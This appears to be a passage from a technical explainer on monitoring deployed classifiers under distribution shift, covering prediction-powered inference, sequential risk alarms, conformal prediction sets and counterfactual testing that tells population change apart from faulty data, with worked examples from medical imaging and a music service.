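The weight ω determines how much the predictions affect the estimate. Suppose 10 of 100 audited images are misclassified, and the model's average predicted error is 8% on the audited images and 11% on all 5,000. The audited images happened to be slightly easier than average, so with ω = 1 the estimate rises by the 3-point difference, from 10% to 13%. If the model is biased, the bias affects both averages and cancels out.

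Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, prove that with a well-chosen ω and large samples, the variance is never higher than with the labels alone. For an error rate, their formula multiplies the variance by

1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)

where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual errors, n is the number of labelled inputs and N the number of unlabelled ones. With 100 labels and 4,900 unlabelled images, a correlation of 0.5 makes the estimate as precise as 132 labels would, and a correlation of 0.8 as precise as 268. Zou and colleagues also extend the method to the AUC and to the share of sick patients that a classifier detects, which matters more than the error rate when a disease is rare.

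The method needs predictions that differ between inputs, such as those based on confidence. A map from batch distance to error predicts the same error rate for every image in the batch, so the two averages are equal and the correction is zero.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines this method with a sequential alarm. At each step, the monitor receives 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs. A larger network predicts the missing labels. The false-alarm guarantee does not depend on how accurate these predictions are.

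In a test with increasingly noisy images, the average error passed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and a monitor using only labels at about step 800, while a label-free monitor raised none during the test. In a second test, with a language model answering questions, the error passed the limit at step 280, the combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the labels-only monitor at about step 530. Adding unlabelled inputs therefore gave a modest gain, shortening the delay by roughly 20% in the first test and 12% in the second. Zhang and colleagues allowed a fairly high false-alarm rate of 25% over the whole run.

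### Prediction sets and unavoidable labels

Some classifiers return a prediction set, a list of labels meant to contain the true one. A doctor might want the list to contain the right diagnosis for at least 90% of patients with each disease. Han and colleagues proved that, without new labels, no method can guarantee this for every shift and still keep the lists short. Listing every disease for every patient would meet the guarantee, but it wouldn't help the doctor. The result doesn't rule out guarantees without new labels under covariate shift, label shift or another assumption that links the old and new populations.

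When no such assumption is safe, Han and colleagues calculate how many labels an audit needs. To exclude a class from any list with 95% confidence in the guarantee, their procedure needs at least

log(0.05 / 2K) / log(0.9)

labelled examples of that class, rounded up, where K is the number of classes. With two classes this is 42 and with ten it is 57. The numbers seem small, but they refer to examples of each class. If 1.2% of patients have pneumonia, as in the NIH images, a random audit would need about 3,500 labelled X-rays to include 42 of them. A precise threshold takes many more, since halving the permitted error again requires about four times as many labels.

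*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses a small labelled deployment sample in another way. Half of the sample trains an audit model to predict which inputs the classifier gets right, and the other half sets the threshold for including a label in a patient's list. The lists then contain the true label often enough on average over all patients, though not necessarily for each disease. The audit model can use an input's distance from the training data as a feature. Because it learns from deployment labels, it can give distance little weight if unfamiliar images are easy to classify.

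### Population change or faulty data

Even a correct alarm does not show what to fix. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music service that predicts which customers will cancel and sees a sharp drop in recorded listening. Customers may be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel and the model may need retraining. Or the program that matches customers with their listening records may have failed and filled in zeros, in which case customers are as loyal as before and the service needs to repair the data.

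The two causes can produce the same inputs and therefore the same shift distance, but they affect the model differently. Leest and colleagues simulated both and estimated the model's F1 score, which combines the share of cancellations it finds with the share of its warnings that are right. Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed. Its estimate was off by 0.01 when customers really did listen less, but by 0.16 when the matching failed, which was worse than the 0.09 error from assuming no change. A map fitted on batches with different mixes of customers could be wrong in the same way.

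Counterfactual model testing uses operational records from data systems, such as how often matching failed, to reproduce the observed faults in old labelled data. It then reweights those data to resemble the current population, using only columns that the faults did not affect. Running the model on the result gives an estimate of its current performance. Repeating the test with one fault removed gives an estimate of how much repairing that fault would help.

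When data was missing in the music service, the estimated accuracy was off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. The faults were simulated, and the method usually had information about all of them, which made the test easier than a real incident. The method also missed a sharp drop in performance in a week when the cancellation rate nearly doubled for unknown reasons.

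The estimated gains can help engineers decide what to repair first. In one week of the simulation, matching failed for many customers, but repairing it would have gained little. Correcting a wrongly coded payment type would have gained the most. In another week, updating the listening records would have lowered the F1 score. Similarly, a hospital that gets an alarm after a software update could apply the update's changes to old labelled X-rays before deciding whether to retrain the classifier or repair the image export.
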